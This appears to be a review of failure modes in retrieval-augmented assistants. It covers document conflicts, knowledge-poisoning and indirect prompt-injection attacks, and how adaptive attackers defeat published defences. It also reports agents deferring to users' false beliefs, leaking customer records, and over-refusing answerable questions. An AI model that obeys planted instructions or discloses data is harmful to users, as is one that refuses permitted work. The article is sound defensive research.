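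Liu and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. The detailed rules require the kind of attribution that is easy to split into one-sided claims, which could explain why they did no better than the simpler request. Finding out whether the prompts really failed would require human ratings of the same reports.

One remedy would be to treat the attribution as part of the claim. The 2026 handbook contradicts "Parental leave is 12 weeks" but not "The 2024 handbook gives 12 weeks." Until a judge reliably makes that distinction, the score is more useful for finding claims for a person to review than for comparing prompts.

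For GPT-5.4-Mini with the plain prompt, the contradiction ratio averaged 0.146 over all claims. About half the claims were conflicted, so on average at most roughly 28% of the relevant documents can have contradicted a conflicted claim. The model mostly followed the majority of documents, which is reasonable if the documents are independent but risky if they copy one another.

### Several problems in one set of documents

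An assistant may have to list several valid answers while rejecting a false one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces the RAMDocs dataset to test this. Each of its 500 questions has one to three valid answers because different people or things share a name. One to three documents support each valid answer, and up to two false and two irrelevant documents accompany them. Asked for Michael Jordan's birth year, a model should give 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, and leave out 1998, which comes from an altered document. A response counts as correct only if it contains every valid answer and no false one.

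Wang and colleagues also proposed MADAM-RAG, a method that gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, compares these answers and writes a summary with reasons. The first copies read the summary and can revise their answers, and the process repeats for up to three rounds. This prevents longer or more numerous documents from outweighing the others.

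They compared it with Astute RAG, which has the model write down what it already knows, groups this text and the retrieved documents by whether they agree, and answers from the most reliable group. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini on RAMDocs and on two datasets that each cover only one of the problems.

| Method | False documents (FaithEval) | Ambiguous names (AmbigDocs) | Both, plus irrelevant documents (RAMDocs) |
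|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 31.0% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| All documents in one prompt | 21.0% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| Astute RAG | 34.0% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| MADAM-RAG | 38.5% | 63.0% | 28.0% |

MADAM-RAG did best on all three datasets, but on RAMDocs it gained only 3 percentage points over a single prompt. Its best result there, with Llama 3.3 70B, was 34.4%, compared with 32.6% for the single prompt. On FaithEval, Llama gained 19 points from the aggregator, which compares the separate answers, and about 5 from the extra rounds of debate.

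The approach was less accurate when false documents outnumbered true ones. In one test, Wang and colleagues gave each of two valid answers a single supporting document, then added up to three documents supporting a false answer. Accuracy fell by 46% with both the single prompt and Astute RAG. MADAM-RAG, whose debate can use only the evidence its participants have, remained more accurate than both but also got worse.

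Later results make the method look less robust. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapted it to conflicts between Chinese and English documents. The adapted version beat single prompts on the original test, but simple rules that exploited the documents' fixed wording got a perfect score. When the researchers rewrote the documents in more natural language, the adapted method did worse than a single prompt. The weak step was extracting the right answer from each document, which must be done before the answers can be compared.

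Natural conflicts are a better test of whether such methods would help in practice. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used 100 questions for which Google had returned conflicting pages. A standard pipeline with GPT-4o-mini answered 48% correctly, and the best of five more elaborate methods answered 59%. The second-best method reached 56%, but a three-point difference means little with 100 questions. Special handling of conflicts probably helps, but even the best method got about four in ten answers wrong.

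### Matching the reply to the conflict

Treating all conflicts between documents alike can reduce accuracy. Astute RAG, which chooses one reliable group of documents, improved GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 13 percentage points on questions with false documents. It reduced accuracy by more than 36 points on questions about ambiguous names, where the right answer needs several groups.

An alternative is to identify the type of conflict first. In 2025, Cattan and colleagues created CONFLICTS, a dataset of real web search results in which experts labelled the type of conflict. It tests both whether a model recognises the type and whether it responds suitably. According to *Architecture Matters* (2026), Cattan and colleagues found that telling a model the type of conflict improved accuracy by about 24 percentage points.

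That figure is probably close to the best a developer could achieve, because nobody supplies the type in a working assistant. A model would have to predict it, and a wrong prediction could do harm. If the assistant treated the disagreement between the two handbooks as a difference of opinion, it would present 12 and 16 weeks as equally valid. In this case, recording the year and status with each chunk would help more than a more accurate classifier.

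### Documents against parametric knowledge

A document can also contradict what the model learned in training. Sometimes the document is wrong and the model could have corrected it. In the FaithEval results above, GPT-4o-mini answered 31% of questions correctly without documents but only 21% with them. In other cases, the document is right and the model's knowledge is out of date.

Safeguards that favour either the documents or the model's parametric knowledge therefore lose some accuracy when the other is right. Context-aware decoding compares the model's predictions with and without the documents and strengthens whatever the documents changed. This helps when the model would otherwise repeat an outdated fact, but it also gives a false document more influence on the answer. Yang and colleagues point out that it treats the documents as a block, so it can't help to choose between two of them.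 Comparing documents with parametric knowledge protects against false documents but causes a lot of over-refusal, as in Setiawan's test.

When an assistant answers questions from a staff handbook, the documents should take precedence over what the model learned in training, because the training data probably contains nothing reliable about the company's leave policy. When an assistant searches the open web, neither source can safely take precedence on every question.

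The format of the evidence can also influence which source a model relies on. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested conflicts between ordinary text and a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as "Colonia Roma, located in, Mexico City". For 802 questions that either source could answer alone, they replaced the correct answer in one source with a plausible wrong one.

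| Exact-match accuracy | Sources agree | False triples, correct text | False text, correct triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.3% | 32.1% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.4% | 30.3% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 32.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 7.6% | 52.4% |

All four models did worse when the triples were false, so they tended to rely on the triples. Asking for step-by-step reasoning could shift their preference towards the text, but neither preference depends much on which source is right.

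The accuracy figures support this reading. If a model chose a side without knowing which was true, its accuracies in the two conflict conditions would add up to roughly its accuracy when the sources agree. For GPT-5.1, they add up to 84%, compared with 87% when the sources agree. The questions concern real facts, many of which the model had probably learned, but this seems to have helped it little. Some of the errors may be answers that listed both candidates, which exact matching counts as wrong.

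To handle such conflicts, Zhao and colleagues have the model first list every answer that some source supports, with an explanation for each, and then choose one. On questions that needed both sources and had misleading triples, this improved GPT-4o's scores by 20% compared with a prompt that warned of conflicts. A developer could also show the employee this list when the explanations don't make clear which answer to choose.

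### Agents that act on a conflict

An assistant that can take actions may do more damage by acting on an error than by stating one. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as agents in 238 simulated conversations with three kinds of conflict. In the first, the user's request rests on a false belief about the world. In the second, a shop customer gives an email address that matches an account and a name that doesn't. In the third, the user wants a personal assistant to use a contact record that other records show to be outdated. The agent has to point out the conflict and avoid any forbidden action. The table gives the success rates for five of the models after human reviewers checked the automatic grades.

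| Model | False belief | Mismatched identity | Outdated record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | 51% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 73% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7% | 51% | 80% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 62% | 66% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 68% | 38% | 67% |

No model did well in every scenario, and success with one kind of conflict didn't predict success with another. Each scenario has fewer than 100 tasks and each model attempted them once, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the gap between Gemini's 7% and 80% is far too large for that.

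In one task, a user who believed sushi came from Korea asked for the import tariff on it based on its country of origin. Most agents calculated the Korean tariff without comment. In similar tasks about birthplaces, models began to reason correctly only when the user sounded less certain. This suggests that the models had the right information but deferred to the user.

In the shop scenario, agents disclosed addresses and order histories despite the mismatched name. It made no difference whether the false details resembled the real ones or how complicated the customer's request was, so the agents apparently weren't comparing the two fields at all.

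Models sometimes detected a conflict but still used the wrong information later in the conversation. In one case, the records contained a valid phone number and an old one labelled as not in use. Some models, including GPT-5.1, first recognised that the old number had expired but used it after the user insisted, so a test that ended after the first reply would have missed the error.

The customers and records were artificial, so these results don't show how often such errors happen in real services. The success rates may also understate safe behaviour, because an agent that used the correct phone number without mentioning the conflict would fail. Lyu and colleagues recommend that ordinary program code, not the model, check identities and permissions before any action. In the parental leave example, the tool that books the leave could read the entitlement from the personnel system and reject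 a request based on the wrong handbook.

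## Security tests with planted documents

Document conflicts can arise by accident, but an attacker can also plant a document. In knowledge poisoning, the document contains a false claim, and the attacker writes it so that the retriever selects it and the generator bases its answer on it. For example, a fake intranet page might give parental leave as 20 weeks. In indirect prompt injection, the document contains instructions to the model. An email assistant asked for a summary might open such a file and delete the user's messages.

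A defence against one threat may give no protection against the other. For example, a model that ignores every instruction in its documents would still repeat the 20-week figure.

### How few documents an attacker needs

Research on knowledge poisoning grew quickly after *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The paper's attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the collection by editing a Wikipedia page, putting up a website or working for the company that owns the documents. The attacker can't read the rest of the collection or query the model. With five planted texts per question among about 2.7 million genuine ones, the assistant gave the false answer to 97% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

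A large collection offers little protection because the planted texts only have to outrank the others on one question. The assistant retrieved five texts at a time, so all five could be planted. The attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) needs only one planted text per question.

### Answering from each document separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence called RobustRAG. Like MADAM-RAG, it generates a separate answer from each passage, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own answer. It then combines the answers by counting instead of by debate. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. For short answers, it counts the keywords in the separate answers and has the model write a final answer from only the frequent ones.

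Suppose the assistant retrieves ten passages and an attacker plants *m* documents, which push out the *m* lowest-ranked genuine ones. If every genuine passage states the right answer, that answer gets 10 − *m* votes and the attacker's gets *m*, so the right answer wins against up to four planted documents and ties against five.

Most searches return fewer useful passages. If only the top four state the right answer and the model replies "I don't know" to the rest, the vote still gives the right answer with up to three planted documents. If two of the remaining passages agree on a different answer, that limit falls to one. In the staff handbook example, one handbook gives 16 weeks and the other 12, so the vote is tied even with no planted documents.

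Xiang and colleagues tested keyword counting with one planted passage among ten. With Mistral 7B on a set of questions about recent news, it lowered the success rate of planted falsehoods from 80% to 15%, and of planted instructions from 66% to 15%. Accuracy under either attack was 72%, about the same as without an attack.

They also calculated that for 38% of the questions, no single planted passage, whatever its wording, could make the answer wrong. The accuracy against the worst possible attacker is therefore between 38% and 72%.

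Xiang and colleagues' method loses information when an answer depends on several passages. In a chained question, one passage may name the department and another its approver, so neither gives the answer alone. The method can group neighbouring passages, but with groups of three, ten passages become four groups, and the vote then tolerates only one planted document. Two passages in random positions would still share a group only 20% of the time. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting the question into single-hop parts, but each part then needs its own majority.

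Keyword counting can also drop parts of the answer to a parallel question. In the short-answer set-up, if six or more passages produce an answer, a keyword is kept only if it appears in at least two of those answers. If only one passage mentions part-time staff, the final answer leaves them out. Tu and colleagues' selection rule would make this more likely, because it avoids repeated evidence.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested an adapted version of the keyword-counting defence with Llama 3 8B, five retrieved passages and 100 questions per dataset. With one planted passage per question, the defence reduced the share of answers containing the false claim from 64% to 42% on Natural Questions, where most questions need one passage. On HotpotQA, a multi-hop set, the share stayed at 60% because the defence prevented 15 such answers but introduced 15 others.

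### Filters and lists of trusted sources

Filters are meant to remove planted documents before the generator receives them, and they do well in their developers' own tests. *TRIS* (2026) reports that its filter lowered attack success on three datasets from 67% to 3%, from 87% to 14%, and from 64% to 4%. The filter can add 16 to 19 seconds per question, which few users would accept.

Some filters look for a passage that stands out and others look for a group of similar passages, but each kind misses some types of attack. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that compare the passages' retrieval scores and make the assistant abstain if the pattern looks unusual. On HotpotQA, the detectors caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that planted one passage per question, but none of the 96 that planted five.

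*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and removes the most suspicious cluster of similar passages. With five planted passages per question, the standard poisoning attack then succeeded on average 1% to 8% of the time, depending on the dataset. But the filter only removes clusters of at least three passages, so it would let a single planted document through. Three genuine passages that agree closely could also look suspicious, and the filter removed 3% to 10% of genuine passages.

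Planted test documents can make a filter look better than it is. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that many evaluations use planted documents with the same telltale feature in their wording. When they removed the feature and changed nothing else, the retriever still found 93% of the documents, but the share that one published filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. The released version of another filter, TrustRAG, performed about the same as before and still removed 98% of the documents.

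TrustRAG also removed 12% of the genuine passages in that test. If it removed the same share on ordinary questions, the assistant would lose at least one passage about 32% of the time when a question needed three. Of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 don't report how many genuine documents the filter removes at its developers' recommended setting.

Attack success rates also depend on how researchers count successes. With one planted passage per question, Dahal and Xiong found the false claim in 60% of HotpotQA answers both with and without an adapted version of TrustRAG. But in many of the defended answers, the model mentioned the claim only to question it. When a judge model counted only answers that endorsed the claim, the rate was 35% without TrustRAG and 11% with it. The defense's effect on ordinary questions is unclear because, for most of the defended answers,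 the judge could not decide whether they were correct.

An instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence increased endorsements of the false claim from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions, by the same judge's count.

A source allow-list restricts retrieval to documents from approved sources. It has an advantage over filters that examine only the text, because the attacker controls the text, as *RAGSentinel* (2026) notes. But an allow-list does not stop an insider or someone who can edit an approved page. Its success rate depends on who can write to the approved sources, so a benchmark can't supply a general figure. In Kumar and Sahaym's test, source labels identified the planted documents perfectly, but only because the researchers had assigned the labels themselves.

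### Why a fixed test understates the residual rate

A fixed test contains attacks that someone wrote before the defence existed or without knowing how it works. A real attacker can revise an attack after seeing it fail. Even an attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts can benefit from making more of them. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 150 attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%, chance of succeeding at least once.

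Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to get harmful answers, with attackers who adapted to each one. The original papers reported attack success near zero for most of the defences, but the adapting attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Two of the defences rely on the prompt, one by marking which text is trustworthy and the other by repeating the user's request after the retrieved text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search for better attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who found hundreds of successful attacks on these two defences.

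Other studies found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, with one small model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. In the fixed test of *TRIS*, 3% of attacks on Natural Questions succeeded. When an attacker rephrased the planted documents to get past it, 32% succeeded, or 15% with an additional consistency check. The gap depends on how much effort the attacker makes, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts and what the attacker knew.

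The guarantee that Xiang and colleagues calculated doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every possible wording. But it holds only if the attacker plants no more than a stated number of passages.

### Training models to ignore instructions in documents

Developers also train models to treat retrieved text as information, not commands. Training on attacks that succeeded against an earlier model may not protect against new ones, because hand-written attacks cover too few cases. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes training on a much wider range of situations and attacks to address this.

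When researchers reused fixed attacks from a public competition, fewer than 1% succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this means prompt injection is solved.

The test used 100 scenarios in which a model uses tools for a user, for example to book a tutoring session. The attacker, a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes on what had worked, could add text to the last result the model received. An attempt succeeded if the model then made a specific, unrelated tool call, such as recording someone's blood pressure. The group had up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

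| Model under attack | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 attempts | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |

The newer Gemini models resist attacks much better than Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the figures don't show how much of this comes from training against injections, since the models differ in other ways. A resistance score can also go out of date when attackers improve, even if the model stays the same. Gemini 4 Argon withstood every attack by the weaker attacker but failed in a third of the scenarios against the stronger one.

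The success rates may be higher than they would be for deployed assistants. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the protections that Google runs outside its models, and they chose harmless goals, which a model has less reason to refuse. A separate test had those protections on but used a different attacker and mostly different scenarios. In that test, Gemini 3.6 Flash failed in 6 of 80 cases within 25 attempts.

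### Limiting what the assistant can do

The remaining defence is to limit the damage from attacks that get through. An assistant that answers questions about a staff handbook doesn't need to send emails or change records, so the developer can leave those tools out. If an assistant does need them, ordinary program code can check each action before it happens.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence for checks outside the model. An adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from a model under nine set-ups. Three leading models with only their default protections leaked every secret, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

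That test did not involve planted documents, and a secret is unusually easy to check for if the developer knows exactly what must not appear. Code can't detect that "20 weeks" is false without the right figure. Limits on actions therefore help mainly against planted instructions, and an assistant with no tools can still give an employee a false answer.

### Why error classifications leave planted documents out

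The seven failure points of Barnett and colleagues and the pipeline stages of Leung and colleagues have no class for planted documents. One likely reason is that researchers usually build such schemes from wrong answers to ordinary questions, in collections that nobody has attacked. The schemes also assign each error to the component that caused it, but with a planted document every component may work as intended, since the retriever finds a relevant passage and the generator reports it faithfully.

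Security researchers have their own classifications, which serve a different purpose. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts attacks by the part of the system where the attacker gets in. An operator who has only a wrong answer may not know which part that was.

Without a class for planted documents, a labeller would probably record the 20-week answer as a document conflict, or as no error, because the cited page supports it. The developer might then add dates to the chunks, which doesn't help if the attacker can write a recent date on the page. The right response would be to find out who added the page and what else that person changed.

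An average error rate hides these cases too. If an attacker targets 5 of 10,000 equally common questions and always succeeds, the overall error rate rises by at most 0.05 percentage points, although everyone who asks one of the five gets a false answer.

The omission can also hide errors that the defences cause. If a filter removes a genuine passage, a labeller who sees only what the generator received would record a retrieval error, and the developer might replace a retriever that was working properly.

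## Error counts before and after a repair

Controlled tests show that a certain kind of input causes errors, but not how common each kind of error is in a complete assistant. To measure this, researchers run the assistant on many questions, label every wrong answer with a cause, repair the most common causes and label again. Leung and colleagues completed this cycle, and their results show how a successful repair can appear to make the assistant worse.

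### Four stages and sixteen types

Leung and colleagues' pipeline split documents into chunks of 128 tokens with an overlap of 25. For each question it retrieved eight chunks, and a reranker passed the best five to Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. They ran the pipeline on 3,108 English questions about material such as company reports, court judgments and hospital records. A judge model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with a reference answer and marked 832 (27%) as wrong.

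The classification scheme assigns each error to one of four stages (chunking, retrieval, reranking and generation) and to one of 16 types within those stages. It excludes faults in the documents by design, so it has no category for an answer of "12 weeks" taken from an outdated handbook.

Some error types overlap. In one example, the question was about a company's total liabilities at the end of 2019, which were not in the documents. The assistant added and subtracted unrelated sums, such as the cost of an acquisition, and arrived at $85 million. Leung and colleagues call this overreliance on parametric knowledge, because the method came from the model's general knowledge of finance, but it is equally a failure to abstain.

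Labelling by hand is slow, and only people who know how each stage works can do it. Leung and colleagues annotated 406 of the 832 answers themselves and built an automatic classifier, RAGEC, to label all of them. RAGEC first has a language model pick out the chunks needed for the correct answer. It then works backwards through the pipeline:

1. If more than half of the needed chunks reached the generator, it records a generation error. It does the same if it finds no needed chunks, which usually means that the question is unanswerable.
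2. Otherwise, if the reranker discarded a needed chunk, it records a reranking error.
3. Otherwise, a language model lists the main concepts in the question and looks for them in the needed chunks. If fewer than 80% appear there, RAGEC records a chunking error, and if not, a retrieval error.

Finally, a language model chooses the type of error within that stage. It does this ten times, and RAGEC keeps the most frequent choice.

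### The repair

According to RAGEC, most chunking errors came from cuts that separated a statement from the words it depended on. Most retrieval and reranking errors occurred because needed chunks never reached the generator. Leung and colleagues therefore cut the documents at sentence boundaries instead of a fixed length, retrieved more chunks and passed more of them to the generator. When they reran the same questions, errors fell from 832 to 534, or 17% of all questions.

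| Stage | Type | What goes wrong | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Overchunking | Chunks are too small and fragmentary | 0 | 0 |
| Chunking | Underchunking | Chunks are too large and mix topics | 32 | 10 |
| Chunking | Context mismatch | A cut separates text that belongs together | 207 | 78 |
| Retrieval | Missed retrieval | The search misses relevant chunks | 229 | 122 |
| Retrieval | Low relevance | The chunks relate only loosely to the question | 33 | 8 |
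| Retrieval | Semantic drift | The chunks match keywords but not the intent | 0 | 0 |
| Reranking | Low recall | The reranker drops a needed chunk | 53 | 28 |
| Reranking | Low precision | The reranker promotes irrelevant chunks | 6 | 0 |
| Generation | Abstention failure | The model answers when it should abstain | 6 | 5 |
| Generation | Fabricated content | The model invents information | 34 | 53 |
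| Generation | Parametric overreliance | The model uses its own knowledge instead of the documents | 4 | 0 |
| Generation | Incomplete answer | The answer is correct but omits important details | 17 | 26 |
| Generation | Misinterpretation | The model misrepresents the retrieved text | 178 | 164 |
| Generation | Contextual misalignment | The answer is true but addresses another question | 14 | 8 |
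| Generation | Chronological inconsistency | The model confuses dates or their order | 3 | 13 |
| Generation | Numerical error | The model gets a figure or calculation wrong | 16 | 19 |

Chunking errors fell from 239 to 88, retrieval errors from 262 to 130 and reranking errors from 59 to 28. Generation errors rose from 272 to 288, and their share of all errors rose from 32.7% to 53.9%. Four types of generation error rose by a total of 41, and the other four fell by a total of 25. Misinterpretation errors fell slightly but were the most common type after the repair, at 31% of all remaining errors.

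Leung and colleagues changed the chunking and the number of chunks at the same time, so the counts don't show how much each change contributed. They also chose the changes by studying errors on the same questions they used for the second run, which may make the result look slightly better than it would on new questions.

### Did the generator get worse?

Li and colleagues' formula predicts more generation errors when retrieval improves, even if the generator is as accurate as before. The increase from 32.7% to 53.9% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the generator became less accurate.

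Before the repair, RAGEC attributed 560 errors to earlier stages, and the generator got 272 of the remaining 2,548 questions wrong, or 10.7%. After the repair, RAGEC attributed 246 errors to earlier stages, and the generator got 288 of the remaining 2,862 questions wrong, or 10.1%. At the old rate, the generator would have made about 305 errors. These rates are approximate because the remaining questions include some that the generator answered correctly without the evidence.

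The increase in errors about dates also suggests that earlier faults had hidden later ones. Suppose a user asks which of two companies changed its board first. If the search finds only one date, the error counts as a retrieval error. Once the search finds both, the generator can put them in the wrong order, which it couldn't do with only one date.

This account explains fabricated content less well, because a model can invent information with or without the evidence. The extra chunks may have distracted the generator and made it slightly less accurate on some questions.

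RAGEC's rule for generation errors could also have raised the count. Suppose an answer needs four chunks and two reach the generator. That isn't more than half, so RAGEC assigns the error to an earlier stage. If wider retrieval delivers a third chunk, RAGEC assigns the error to the generator, even if the answer is still wrong because the fourth is missing. The new way of splitting documents also changed which chunks counted as needed.

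The labels are unreliable. Leung and colleagues annotated 406 answers and confirmed 377 as errors. RAGEC's labels matched theirs on the stage for 57.8% of these errors and on the type for 40.3%. Cohen's kappa for the stage, calculated from their table of labels, is about 0.41. RAGEC assigned 122 of the 377 errors to the generator, but the annotators agreed in only 62 of those cases and traced 40 of the other 60 to retrieval. Some of the disagreement arises because the annotators looked for the earliest fault, while RAGEC starts at the end of the pipeline.

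If RAGEC made the same kinds of mistakes on all the errors, before and after the repair, the annotators would have found about 201 generation errors before it and 176 after. Generation errors would still have risen as a share of all errors, from 24% to 33%, but their number would have fallen. These figures are only an illustration, because RAGEC's mistakes may have changed after the repair, but they show that an increase of 16 errors is well within the classifier's margin of error.

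A developer can't detect this problem by checking whether the classifier is consistent. For 388 of the 832 errors, the language model gave the same type all ten times. The obvious alternatives were worse. When Leung and colleagues gave a model all the information at once and asked for the type directly, its answer matched theirs on the stage in 41.1% of cases. A version that worked forwards from chunking reached 47.5%, but it classified no chunking errors correctly because it had no information about what later stages had done with the chunks.

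Hidden errors and the labelling rule are enough to explain the small increase, so on balance the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the generator got worse. Comparing each question's labels before and after the repair would test this. If most of the new generation errors are on questions that used to fail at an earlier stage, the earlier faults were probably hiding them. The repair probably caused them if most are on questions the assistant used to answer correctly.

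### Questions about two people or companies

Leung and colleagues illustrate each type of error with a real example from their pipeline, and in six of the 16 the question asks about two people or companies. The financing of two companies illustrates missed retrieval, and the question of which defendant had the longer sentence illustrates low recall in reranking. The other four are:

- Semantic drift: The question asked for the sentences of two defendants. The retrieved chunks covered both cases but contained only one of the sentences, so the answer left out the other.
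- Misinterpretation: The question again asked for two defendants' sentences. The answer gave one defendant four years and stated that the other had 30 days to appeal, as if the two cases were connected.
- Chronological inconsistency: According to the answer, a change of directors in December 2021 came earlier than one in October 2021. The October date was also wrong.
- Numerical error: When comparing how much two companies had reduced their liabilities, the model wrongly added two figures and reported $50 million instead of $30 million.

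One type of input can therefore cause errors at three stages. A developer who counts errors only by stage would probably treat these as separate problems and might never notice that questions about two entities are unusually error-prone.

The examples don't show how often this happens, because Leung and colleagues selected them as illustrations and don't report error rates by type of question. Developers who label questions by type, as well as labelling errors, could calculate the share of two-entity questions that the assistant gets wrong and see whether splitting such questions lowers it.

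### Errors that remain in other assistants

The mix of errors depends heavily on the documents and the system. Leung and colleagues' classifier traced 31% of errors on 3,601 Chinese questions to reranking, compared with 7% in English, although the two pipelines used the same models. It traced 76% of errors on questions about Wikipedia passages to generation. The best repair to make first would therefore differ between these cases.

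The mix of errors also changes when developers add safeguards. *CiteGuard-RAG* (Barua, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built around an answer checker. A sentence passes if it cites a retrieved chunk and resembles that chunk closely enough in wording or meaning. If a draft fails, the model rewrites it once, and if the rewrite also fails, the assistant refuses to answer.

On 150 questions about US housing law, the assistant's answers were correct and grounded 98.3% of the time. Most of the remaining errors were false refusals, which affected 1.8% of answerable questions, or answers that the documents supported but that broke the citation rules.

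Barua and colleagues found no hallucinations in this test, but they used the system's own lenient criteria. A sentence passes the wording check if at least 10% of its words appear in the cited chunk. "Parental leave is 20 weeks" shares four of its five words with "Parental leave is 16 weeks", so it would pass if it cited the 2026 handbook.

They also switched the checker off, and accuracy fell from 98.3% to 8.7% although retrieval was just as good. Removing the checker can hardly explain such a large drop. With the checker on, the assistant rewrote only 0.9% of its answers, so nearly all the drafts must have passed unchanged, and removing the checker can't have made those drafts wrong. The comparison may have changed something else, such as the instructions on citing, or the score may depend on the checker's output.

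Their tests of other components may have a similar flaw. A simple reranker appeared to lower retrieval accuracy from 99.1% to 87.7%. But the scores for all the rejected search settings could come from a set of 65 questions, and the final version's scores could not, so the versions may not have been tested on the same questions.

False refusals were much more common on other kinds of documents. On 200 questions about privacy policies, the assistant refused 18.7% of the answerable ones. On 50 questions about contracts, it always retrieved the relevant clause but refused 56% of the answerable ones. Barua and colleagues attribute this partly to the task, which requires finding exact clauses instead of answering ordinary questions.

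Over-refusal, where the assistant declines a question it should have answered, is the most likely new error after a developer adds a strict checker. None of the eight generation types that Leung and colleagues define covers it. Their abstention type applies only when the model answers and shouldn't have, so a developer who keeps using their scheme would have no category for over-refusals.

Barua and colleagues sort the remaining errors into five classes but don't count them. One class, "segment mismatch", contains short, supported answers that don't fully match a long reference passage. These may be faults in the scoring, not in the assistant.

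A check made before the assistant answers can also introduce errors. *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) describes an assistant that searches in up to three rounds. After each round, a language model turns the question into a checklist, compares the checklist with the evidence found so far, and decides whether to search for what is missing.

A language model and human reviewers sorted 200 of the assistant's errors by cause. Retrieval caused 32.5% of them, generation 31.0%, the evidence check 24.5%, and the steps that write queries and filter results 12.0%. When the evidence check caused an error, it had most often misread the documents or stopped the search too early.

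The label "retrieval" is misleading here, because the main cause was that the collection didn't contain the information.

The overall percentages also depend on how Aghajani Asl and colleagues sampled the errors. They took the same number from each of four question sets, one of mostly single-hop questions (TriviaQA) and three of multi-hop questions. According to a judge model, the version that combined several models got about 15% of the TriviaQA questions wrong and 31% to 55% of those in the other sets. TriviaQA therefore supplied a quarter of the sample but only about a tenth of all errors.

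The causes of error differ by dataset. Retrieval caused 47% of the errors on TriviaQA, and the evidence check caused 28% to 32% of those on the multi-hop sets. If the sample had reflected the actual number of errors on each dataset, the evidence check's share would probably have been larger than 24.5%.

A judge model rated the evidence check's decisions as correct 72% to 83% of the time on the multi-hop sets but only 54% on TriviaQA. On the multi-hop sets, answers were best after two or three rounds of searching and got worse with a fourth. On TriviaQA, the judge preferred the answers from a single round. Aghajani Asl and colleagues suspect that later rounds add irrelevant passages, which may also explain why fabricated content increased after the repair by Leung and colleagues.

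In technical documentation, a small wording error can make an answer useless. In *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation*, Palnikov and Gavrilova (2026) trained two small Llama models to answer questions about Kubernetes, software for running applications on many computers. They then labelled 50 errors from each model.

| Error | Model with 3 billion parameters | Model with 8 billion parameters |
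|---|---|---|
| The search missed the evidence | 11 | 8 |
| The answer claimed too much | 2 | 2 |
| The answer was incomplete | 17 | 7 |
| A command, version or name was not exactly right | 20 | 33 |

Incomplete answers made up about a quarter of the errors, and inexact details were more than twice as common. The larger model had fewer incomplete answers and more inexact ones in its sample of errors. The samples are the same size however many errors each model made, so they don't show whether the larger model gave more inexact answers overall.

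Palnikov and Gavrilova also counted an answer as an error if its wording differed in any way from the reference answer. A correct paraphrase could therefore end up in the sample, and none of the four labels is for correct answers. About 60% of the test questions required a literal value, such as a setting or a file path, which also makes inexact details more likely to rank first.

These studies can't establish which error is most common in assistants generally, because they count different things as errors and their classes depend on each system's parts. For example, only an assistant with an evidence check can have errors in that check.

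### Whether repairs add up

An assistant usually needs more than one repair, and the combined gain from several repairs does not always equal the sum of their separate gains. Two repairs may fix the same errors, so adding the second removes few more. In other cases, two faults affect the same question, and the answer stays wrong until the developer repairs both. A factorial experiment can detect these effects because it tests the repairs in every combination.

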